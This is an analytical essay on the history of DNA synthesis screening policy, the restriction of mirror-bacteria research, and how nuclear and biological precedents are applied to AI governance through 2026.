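Issues in Science and Technology's *Double-Edged DNA* argued that voluntary guidelines were better than regulation, because regulations are slow to write and hard to change when the technology changes. The government chose voluntary guidelines. Its first guidance, the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), asked suppliers to check every customer and every order of double-stranded DNA and keep records for eight years. If a customer seemed evasive about their identity or wanted a false label on the package, the supplier was supposed to investigate further and, if necessary, call the FBI.

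The guidance told suppliers to flag an order if its closest match in the database was a pathogen or toxin that the government already regulated. Several commenters on the draft objected that unlisted sequences could be dangerous too. Officials agreed, but said nobody knew enough about what makes a pathogen harmful to write clear criteria, and that without them each company would decide differently. That was a reasonable answer in 2010. Officials also promised to review the guidance regularly, but didn't replace it for 13 years.

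The voluntary approach was therefore not very flexible in the government's hands. The companies did better, updating their own shared standard in 2017.

### What a careful company pays

Screening also puts a company at a disadvantage. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, explained in a report published by KPBS (2019) that the price of genes keeps falling but the cost of screening does not. Software handles most orders cheaply, but a near match takes a highly paid expert's time.

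Suppose that software and routine customer checks cost $1 per order. One order in 100 raises a flag, and an expert earning $100 an hour spends two hours on it. That adds an average of $2 per order, for a total of $3. If a supplier's other costs are always 90% of the price, its profit on each order looks like this:

| Price of the order | Profit without screening | Profit with screening |
|---|---|---|
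| $100 | $10.00 | $7.00 |
| $50 | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| $25 | $2.50 | Loss of $0.50 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest expense can become unaffordable as prices fall. A company that screens could raise its price to $28, but its customers could then go to a competitor that doesn't. Nuclear exporters faced the same problem in the 1970s. If every supplier had to screen, all of them could charge the extra $3.

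A company's spending on screening also improves safety less than it should, because a buyer with something to hide has a reason to order from a company that doesn't screen. In 2019, Gronvall proposed requiring everyone with federal research funding to buy from companies that followed the guidelines, so that screening would win customers. The government adopted the idea in 2024.

### Guidance becomes a funding condition

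The government first revised its guidance. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) extended screening to RNA and single-stranded DNA, and covered makers of benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. It set a minimum length for screening of 200 nucleotides and recommended lowering this to 50 within three years. It also asked suppliers to flag sequences known to contribute to disease, even those from unregulated organisms, as soon as practical. The guidance was still voluntary.

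OSTP (2024), the White House science office, then announced that researchers with federal money would have to buy from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers would sign a statement that they met the requirements and could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The requirements were due to start on 26 April 2025, after a grace period, according to the center's guidance for suppliers, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

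Nine days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that the order required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came 15 months late, after 13 October 2026, when suppliers were supposed to start flagging sequences by their function, whether or not they resembled a listed pathogen. Eleven days before that date, Ram complained that the government still hadn't issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

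### The November 2026 policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. The main change from 2024 is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers. NIST will also test the screening systems, write the standards, and maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them.

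The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI's) *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the details, which the table compares with the earlier guidance:

| | 2010 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Condition of federal life sciences funding |
| Orders to screen | All double-stranded DNA | DNA and RNA of 200 nucleotides or more, falling to 50 | DNA and RNA of 50 nucleotides or more |
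| Who tests the screening | Nobody | Nobody | NIST |
| Benchtop machines | Not covered | Sell only to legitimate customers | Machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Records | Eight years | At least three years for flagged orders | At least eight years |

A benchtop machine can work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified. Screening systems must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report any concerns they can't resolve. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible.

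The lower limit of 50 nucleotides brings many more orders under screening. It will probably produce more false alarms, because short stretches of DNA are more likely to also occur in harmless organisms. Suppliers will have to pay experts to review some of these, and the cost will depend largely on how well NIST's method separates dangerous sequences from harmless ones.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027, more than 25 years after the poliovirus announcement:

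| Step | Date | Lag since July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory board calls for guidelines | 2006 | About 4 years |
| Suppliers form a consortium | 2009 | About 7 years |
| First US guidance | October 2010 | 8 years, 3 months |
| Revised guidance | October 2023 | 21 years, 3 months |
| Funding condition announced | April 2024 | 21 years, 9 months |
| National policy | November 2026 | 24 years, 4 months |
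| Full force | October 2027 | 25 years, 3 months |

Epstein and colleagues describe this history as a series of reactive steps. Each step was reactive, but a laboratory demonstration prompted the first, and nobody is known to have carried out an attack with mail-order DNA. The United States can therefore still claim to have acted before the harm it feared. The long lag suggests that officials felt little urgency without an attack. By contrast, Congress took only eight months after the anthrax letters to restrict who could possess dangerous pathogens.

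### Keeping the software up to date

Tests have found gaps in screening, including for some sequences that AI had redesigned. A study in *Science* reported the gap for AI-redesigned sequences in October 2025, after screening companies had written and distributed fixes, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers worked entirely on computers and did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would be dangerous.

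This was a good outcome, and very different from the case of the H5N1 papers in 2011, when officials learned of the results only after a scientist had described them at a conference. It also supports the old argument for voluntary governance, since the companies fixed their software without new regulation. But someone has to pay for the next repair and make sure that every supplier installs it. The Hindustan Times article points out that a system that passes a test today may not be safe in a year. NIST's testing could put pressure on suppliers to keep their systems up to date if it continues after the first certification.

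Some supporters doubt that screening will always work. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that promotes DNA screening. They expect better software to keep up with AI, but say they would give screening a lower priority if technical advances made it too unreliable. Sentinel has also begun a programme on other parts of the supply chain, such as companies that do laboratory work for hire.

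They aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, and for 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would be caught about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). That would be a serious obstacle for an attacker, especially if a flagged order led to a visit from the FBI, but about 28% of such orders would still get through. An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would have a better chance, which is why Sentinel wants to keep that information confidential.

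### Buyers and machines outside the policy

Like the July 2026 policy on risky experiments, the screening policy depends on federal money. A company or individual without federal funding can still buy from a supplier that checks nothing, and a person planning an attack is unlikely to need a federal grant. Many suppliers serve both federally funded and private customers and may find it easiest to screen everyone, as Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes they will. But NTI notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

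Gronvall worries that the policy applies only within the United States and covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old machines but doesn't require them to. Sentinel knows of nobody who works full-time on securing these machines. Gronvall points out that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA, so she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well.

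NIST may not have the money for its part either. Its duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubts it will get enough to do so much work in so little time. If its tests are late, suppliers could have trouble getting certified before October 2027.

Screening also does little to stop governments. A state with its own laboratories could make whatever DNA it wanted, as the Soviet Union would surely have done. Screening targets individuals and small groups who have the skill to make a pathogen but depend on a company for the DNA. It could prevent some of the worst attacks they might attempt, but it can't block every route to an engineered pandemic.

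### Companies ask for a law

Many of the companies that would have to screen orders support a legal duty to do so. An open letter calling for one appeared on 3 June 2026, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists signatories including the chief executives of two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, and the chair of the suppliers' consortium. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, as did Richard Ebright, a longtime critic of risky virus research.

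The letter warns of a real possibility that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons, though it acknowledges that the evidence on current risk is mixed. It says the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. It also calls for records of all orders, so that investigators can trace threats that screening misses.

The suppliers' support is partly self-interested. Companies that already screen would lose their cheapest competitors, and new companies would face an extra cost. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, among the risks. But a rule that favors careful companies over careless ones is the right remedy for the cost problem, as long as NIST keeps its tests fair to newcomers.

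Two bipartisan bills are before Congress. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026).

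Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress. Its preferred law would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the buyer. A law would be harder for a future president to undo than NSTM-6, which is executive policy.

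Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to screen orders and customers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require companies selling in the European Union to make such checks. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal, which does not appear to have become law by the start of December 2026.

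Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. A foreign company that sells to American universities would have good reason to meet NIST's standards. One that sells only to private customers, or only in countries without such rules, would have no new reason to screen.

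## 2024–2026: Mirror bacteria, restricted before anyone can make them

The United States took more than 24 years to require DNA screening after a laboratory had shown why it might be necessary. Scientists called for a ban on mirror bacteria at least a decade before they expected anyone to be able to make them. Nineteen months after that call, the American government refused to fund attempts to make them.

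Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. All known life builds proteins from "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA and RNA from "right-handed" nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule.

Mirror molecules work as well with each other as ordinary ones do, but they interact differently with ordinary molecules because enzymes and immune cells recognise other molecules largely by shape. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," the biologist Katarzyna Adamala explained in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but their bodies can't use it. Drug developers like mirror molecules because the body is slow to break them down. Unlike these drugs, a mirror bacterium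 could reproduce.

Evolution could not produce a mirror bacterium, because it would have to reverse thousands of molecules at once. Nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from nonliving parts.

### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) set out the danger in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included immunologists, ecologists and synthetic biologists. They thought that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments.

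Most nutrients in nature would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but some have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on those. A mirror version would probably grow slowly, but it would also have few natural enemies. Viruses kill more bacteria than anything else, and they could not reproduce in a mirror cell because the cell could not read their genes. Amoebae might swallow the cell but would struggle to digest it.

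The immune system might fail for similar reasons. It detects most bacteria by the shape of molecules on their surface, and detection triggers an immune response. Immune cells then cut up bacterial proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. Reversed molecules would interfere with both steps. Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. A mirror bacterium that it didn't clear could multiply until it killed its host, even without producing toxins.

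Animals and plants also rely on handed molecules to recognise germs, so many species could become infected and carry the bacteria to new places. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

Whether a mirror bacterium could spread outdoors depends on a balance of births and deaths. The numbers below are invented, and each is a daily figure per 100 cells:

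| | Ordinary bacteria | Mirror bacteria, more food | Mirror bacteria, less food |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cells | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Deaths from viruses and predators | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Net change | 0 | +5 | −5 |

In the middle column, the population doubles about every two weeks, even though the cells divide much more slowly than ordinary ones. In the last column, it halves about every two weeks. A modest difference in food therefore determines whether the bacteria spread worldwide or die out. Nobody has measured how fast a mirror bacterium would grow in soil or water.

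### What scientists have tested

Scientists have studied mirror molecules for decades, but they can't yet make a mirror bacterium to study. In *Microbial Primer*, Cooper and Sweere (2026) describe the evidence for each part of the argument. Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of that warning.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
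| Mirror molecules resist breakdown | Experiment: mirror DNA was still detectable in pond water after a year, ordinary DNA for only a day |
| Mirror proteins provoke weak immune responses | Experiments with individual proteins |
| Mirror bacteria could find enough food in nature | Inference from ordinary bacteria that live on nutrients without handedness |
| Viruses and most predators could not control them | Inference from how these enemies infect or digest bacteria |
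| Infections would often be fatal | Inference, partly from people born with immune disorders |
| They would spread widely, and nobody could remove them | Inference from invasive species and ecology |

The claim about viruses is the safest inference because it follows almost directly from chemistry. The claim about fatal infections is less certain. Cooper and Sweere cite two inherited disorders that each disable part of the immune system and kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables. But those patients die of ordinary germs, which can attach to and invade human tissue, and mirror bacteria's mechanisms for doing so would probably not work.

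The immune system also has defences that don't depend on handedness, such as the corrosive chemicals that some cells release onto whatever they swallow. If the immune system's defences work in parallel, these could partly make up for the ones that fail, but if each defence has to trigger the next, one failure could disable the whole chain.

Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively. The warning shows that a catastrophe is plausible, but not how likely it is.

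Safety measures seem unlikely to make up for this uncertainty. Biologists could design a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient found only in laboratories, much as they used weakened *E. coli* in the 1970s. That would make an accidental escape less dangerous. But Adamala and colleagues point out that once a mirror bacterium existed, somebody could make another without the safeguard. Some existing antibiotics should work against mirror bacteria, but antibiotics usually depend on the patient's immune system as well, and no one could treat whole forests or oceans.

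### Scientists who changed their minds

Some members of the group had spent years working towards mirror life, out of curiosity or because they hoped mirror cells could manufacture drugs. Most of the group initially doubted that mirror bacteria posed a major risk, but changed their minds as they examined the evidence.

*Wired* magazine had raised the danger in a 2010 article headlined "Mirror-image cells could transform science - or kill us all". But this group was the first to work through the risks in detail, and by then chemists were making much larger mirror molecules. The trigger was therefore an analysis rather than an accident or an alarming experiment.

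The scientists who had wanted to make mirror bacteria gave up that goal. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all such work had stopped. Adamala said much the same about the small group of interested researchers, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

Meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, in Manchester that September, and at the National University of Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to the Kazakh news site kz24.news. The biologist John Glass, another of the authors, told *Nature* that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be bad, as Smithsonian Magazine (2025) reported. Official bodies and funders also responded:

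| Date | Who | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nearly 100 people at the Asilomar anniversary meeting | Nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks |
| 2025 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
| September 2025 | Germany's biological safety commission | Saw possible serious risks and called for a broad public debate |
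| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder | Refused to fund work aimed at mirror organisms |
| February 2026 | American and Chinese policy groups | Jointly called for national and international safeguards |
| 2026 | UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers | Called for "red lines" and a global forum |
| July 2026 | US government | Prohibited federal funding |

Other institutions did less. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025, but *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the discussion without giving the academies' own verdict.

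The agreement is impressive, but the responses were not fully independent. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and the scientists who issued the warning worked with institutions around the world to arrange discussions, and the fund asked for the National Academies workshop. People who think the danger is exaggerated may also have been less likely to attend.

### The American funding ban

The July 2026 policy on high-risk research mentions mirror life only briefly, in a footnote that lists the "creation of mirror organisms" among the work that federal agencies may not fund. Wain-Hobson called its inclusion excellent. Since the known researchers had already stopped, the ban probably ended no projects, and its main effect is to discourage anyone from starting again.

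Withholding funding may work better against mirror bacteria than against dangerous viruses, which a single laboratory can modify. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate making mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Few private groups could afford that for a project with no obvious product.

But the cost will probably fall. If it started at $500 million and halved every three years, it would be about $16 million after 15 years and $500,000 after 30. Private laboratories could then afford to try, and the funding ban would not stop them. According to a *Science* report republished by Huxiu, no government had yet prohibited the work by law. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), advises American officials to start on legislation and treaties now because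 both take a long time.

The footnote also covers organisms but doesn't mention their parts. Adamala and colleagues wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, because either would leave much less work to do to create mirror bacteria. Under the American policy, such a project might go to the new review body as "potential" dangerous research, depending on how officials interpret the rules.

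### Objections to a ban

Ratmir Derda, a chemist, and his colleagues argued in a letter to *Science* in February 2025 that the warning underestimates the immune system, which might recognise the sugar chains on a mirror bacterium's surface. British government advisers have noted that reversed molecules could make it harder for the bacterium to infect cells, as well as easier for it to hide.

Cooper and Sweere accept that parts of the immune system could probably bind to mirror molecules, but reply that binding is only one step and that the signals needed for a full response might never arrive. They also think a mirror bacterium wouldn't need the usual means of infection if it could enter through a wound and keep growing. Their answer is reasonable, but it too is an inference. Derda's objection is a reason to think the worst case less likely, but it doesn't show that anyone could safely test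 it with a living mirror cell.

Other scientists worry about how restrictions would affect research on mirror molecules. Zhu (2025), a leading researcher in the field, points out in *Nature* that dozens of groups, including some at drug companies, have studied these molecules for three decades. He objects that the debate shifted abruptly to hard limits on basic research while many questions remained unanswered.

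Adamala and colleagues exempted mirror drugs and most research on mirror molecules. But they also suggested monitoring purchases of some mirror building blocks, and the exemption may have to narrow. At the end of 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned that related research could unintentionally make mirror life easier to create, according to BBC Science Focus. Better tools for making mirror drugs cheaply could also bring a mirror cell closer. Zhu's concern is therefore a stronger objection to future limits on those tools than to a ban on the cell itself.

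Some scientists also call a ban premature. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, propose that scientists stop at agreed points to decide whether exploratory research should continue. Two of the five authors had signed the *Science* warning. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply in the magazine that published the paper, objects that the proposal would guide responsible researchers but pays too little attention to people who want to cause a catastrophe.

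The two approaches are more compatible than this exchange suggests. Decision points are useful for research on parts, where the benefits are real and the danger is indirect. They are less useful for the finished organism, because a mistake could be irreversible, while a ban can be lifted if the evidence changes. A ban also has few drawbacks at present. Adamala and colleagues argue that chemists can make mirror molecules by other means, so medicine would lose little without mirror bacteria.

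### Why scientists could act early

Szilard failed to keep fission research secret in 1939 partly because Joliot-Curie's laboratory had its own reasons to publish. Mirror life had no such rival, since few laboratories were interested, none was close to success, and no company sold a product that depended on it. Some of the people who would have done the work also helped write the warning, as at Asilomar in 1975.

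The boundary was also easy to define, because a mirror cell that can reproduce is clearly different from a mirror molecule. With viruses, regulators have argued for years about which experiments count as dangerous. The clear boundary helped people agree on what to forbid, even while they disagreed about the research that might lead to it.

Mirror bacteria were also easier to restrict because they were still a distant prospect. Collingridge's dilemma was milder than usual, since scientists could infer a lot about the bacteria from mirror molecules long before anyone had invested in making them. The benefits were also distant and speculative, which made them easy to give up. The agreement will be much harder to maintain if somebody finds a valuable use that only mirror cells can serve.

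### How to tell whether the restriction works

If nobody makes a mirror bacterium by 2035, that will be almost no evidence that the restriction worked, because none was expected by then anyway. Better signs would be whether laboratories avoid making complete mirror genomes, whether private funders and other governments adopt the same limits, and whether the remaining technical barriers stay high. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is asking forecasters to map these barriers and estimate how regulation would affect them.

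Secret work would be hard to detect. In October 2026 three researchers in Britain proposed adding fluorescent dyes to a sample and measuring a twist in the light the dyes give off, which should differ between ordinary and mirror cells. Researchers can test the principle on ordinary samples, according to UA.News' *Scientists propose method for detecting mirror life*, but nobody has shown that a working detector is possible.

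Scientists can look for evidence that the ban is mistaken without making a mirror cell. They can test how ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients, which gives a good idea of how mirror bacteria would feed on ordinary nutrients, because each case is the mirror image of the other. If many species starved on realistic mixtures of mirror nutrients, there would be less reason to fear a worldwide invasion. Researchers can also expose immune cells to mirror molecules. They would need to test many defences together, because a strong response from one might not be enough to clear an infection.

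The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has warned that even gathering evidence about mirror life could help someone create it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base*. That risk is a good reason to choose experiments carefully, but not to stop testing. Adamala and colleagues said they would reconsider if "compelling evidence" of safety emerged, but did not specify what would count. Agreeing now on which tests would count would make it harder for either side to change its standard after seeing the results.

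## 2015–2026: How these precedents are used in AI governance

People worried about artificial intelligence have studied nuclear and biological history for guidance. Katja Grace wrote her 2015 study of Szilard's secrecy campaign partly to find out whether people can usefully prepare for a danger that is still years away. AI researchers and companies have since copied particular rules and institutions.

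### The 2017 principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gathered AI researchers and others at Asilomar, where biologists had debated gene splicing in 1975. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. One was that developers should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another was that AI systems that could rapidly improve themselves should be subject to strict controls.

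The 1975 and 2017 Asilomar meetings had little in common except their location. NIH made the biologists' precautions a condition of its grants. The AI principles were much vaguer, and no institution was prepared to enforce them. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but they remained voluntary, and AI companies went on to compete intensely.

In an open letter in March 2023, the same institute proposed something closer to the biologists' moratorium, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the RAND Corporation, notes that developers, including many who had written or signed the letter, promptly ignored the request. He doubts that any moratorium on AI can succeed until developers agree on the risks.

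### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, borrowed from biology more directly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the containment levels of biological laboratories. Anthropic promised to strengthen security and tighten limits on use as its models became more capable of causing harm, and to pause if it could not provide the safeguards a level required. In May 2025 it applied level 3 to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

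Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are less like biosafety levels than the similar names suggest. A biologist usually knows which pathogen a lab will handle before it arrives, while an AI developer has to build a model and test it to find out what it can do. Enforcement also differs, because Anthropic wrote its own policy, judged its own models and could change the policy at will.

In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

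One reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and its rivals don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies. DNA suppliers that pay for screening face a similar problem. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and the new version weakens the promise in that situation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) had already criticised an Anthropic proposal to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without them.

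### An IAEA for AI

The historian Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating AI. Altman and two colleagues also proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects and test whether they met safety standards. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon supported the idea of an AI agency.

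No AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) exists, although the idea is still popular. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at that month's General Assembly mentioned AI, but their proposals varied and included a convention, mandatory testing and a set of global principles. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that more than 30 countries signed a declaration that went no further than exploring whether a new institution was needed. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because governments would struggle to control the technology's spread.

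China has created a different kind of body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai and held its first summit in Beijing in November. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran's delegates asked for affordable access to computing power and models. Their request seems closer to Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology than to the inspections that came with it.

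In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The channel resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. It could reduce misunderstandings after an accident, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Others want to copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) proposes an American agency with about five members, preferably independent of the president. He concedes that recent Supreme Court decisions probably prevent Congress from guaranteeing that independence. If so, he suggests that the president publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause, though no court could enforce that promise. President Trump's dismissal of a nuclear commissioner in 2025 shows how weak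 that protection would be.

### Three studies of the precedents

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 English-language articles, preprints and reports that explicitly draw on nuclear history. She searched academic databases and the web, then followed up the references in the works she found. She included only works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI, examined a nuclear case and made recommendations. They covered the early years of nuclear technology, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

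Hatz finds that the analogy can be useful in three ways even when the technologies differ:

- It supplies concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters a country from trying to dominate others with AI.
- It supplies warnings. Ord used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that AI developers can't leave safety research until the last moment and rely on secrecy to keep their lead.
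- It makes radical proposals easier to discuss. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants has encouraged scholars to consider similar control of AI.

Critics of the nuclear comparison say AI has far more uses than a bomb, spreads as software, belongs mostly to companies and changes too quickly for slow institutions. Hatz replies that these differences are a problem mainly for people who want to copy a nuclear institution wholesale; a precedent is also useful when it shows that an old policy won't work.

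That is a good reason to study the history but gives little reason to rely on it, since a bad analogy can produce concepts and ambitious ideas as well as a good one can. Hatz's selection rules also favoured scholars who thought there were lessons in nuclear history, so her review can't show how often the analogy misleads people. Even so, most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits.

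Wasil and colleagues examined five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. For each, they looked at its purpose, powers and governance, and at a case in which a member broke or obstructed it. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, technical experts who can keep its rules up to date, and benefits that make joining worthwhile. Countries with the most advanced AI would also probably expect a privileged role, as countries with advanced nuclear technology have on the IAEA's board.

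The conclusion about verification fits the record, but inspectors were not the first to expose two of the most serious breaches in the study. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. In an AI agreement, protecting people who report violations may therefore matter as much as inspection.

For RAND, Vermeer compared nuclear technology with genetic engineering, the internet and encryption. He chose them because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. He argues that the right precedent depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs expensive equipment that governments can track, something like nuclear governance could work. If AI turns out to pose little danger, the internet's voluntary standards might be enough.

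The hardest case is AI that is both dangerous and easy to make. Vermeer warns against copying American export controls on encryption, which hurt American software companies while determined users got the software anyway. He prefers the model of genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted institutions agreed on norms. But this model failed once when the technology became easy to use. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. His work broke his country's rules and went against repeated warnings from other scientists. Some researchers knew about it and did not stop it.

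Vermeer also classes genetic engineering as having no dual use, because he treats biological weapons as a separate subject. This leaves out the Soviet biological weapons programme and makes the early governance of genetic engineering look more successful than it was.

### Comparing AI with each technology

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike. They are right about most of the features that determine whether a rule will work, but nuclear technology also includes power reactors, which are sometimes a better match for AI.

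| Feature | AI is closer to | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Nuclear technology, for now | Vermeer, if ordinary computers become sufficient |
| Private ownership | Biology | Scholars who use American reactors as a model |
| Easy copying | Biology | Hendrycks and colleagues, who think developers can secure their models |
| Disputed danger | Biology | Röhrlich, who doubts that Hiroshima settled the nuclear question |
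| Hard-to-measure compliance | Biology | Mauricio Baker, who would count chips |
| Small accidents first | Nuclear reactors | Mengesha, who doubts that there is time to learn from them |

Training the most capable models requires huge numbers of advanced chips, much as making a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of this computing power. But Girish Sastry and colleagues point out, in a work that Hatz reviews, that chips don't give off radiation that inspectors could detect.

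The number of chips needed can also fall. If training a certain model takes 100,000 chips today and better methods cut that number by two-thirds every year, about 400 chips would be enough after five years. Physics sets a minimum on the plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI. Chip controls may therefore delay the spread of a capability without preventing it.

AI differs from early nuclear technology in who owns it. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero, whereas in 1946 the American government owned all the country's bomb material. DNA synthesis is a closer match because private suppliers sell it to private customers. American power reactors are also a closer match, which is why scholars of domestic regulation often study nuclear safety. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, accepts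 that governments have much less control over AI than over nuclear weapons, but thinks nuclear experts should still help because they know how to build agreements between rivals.

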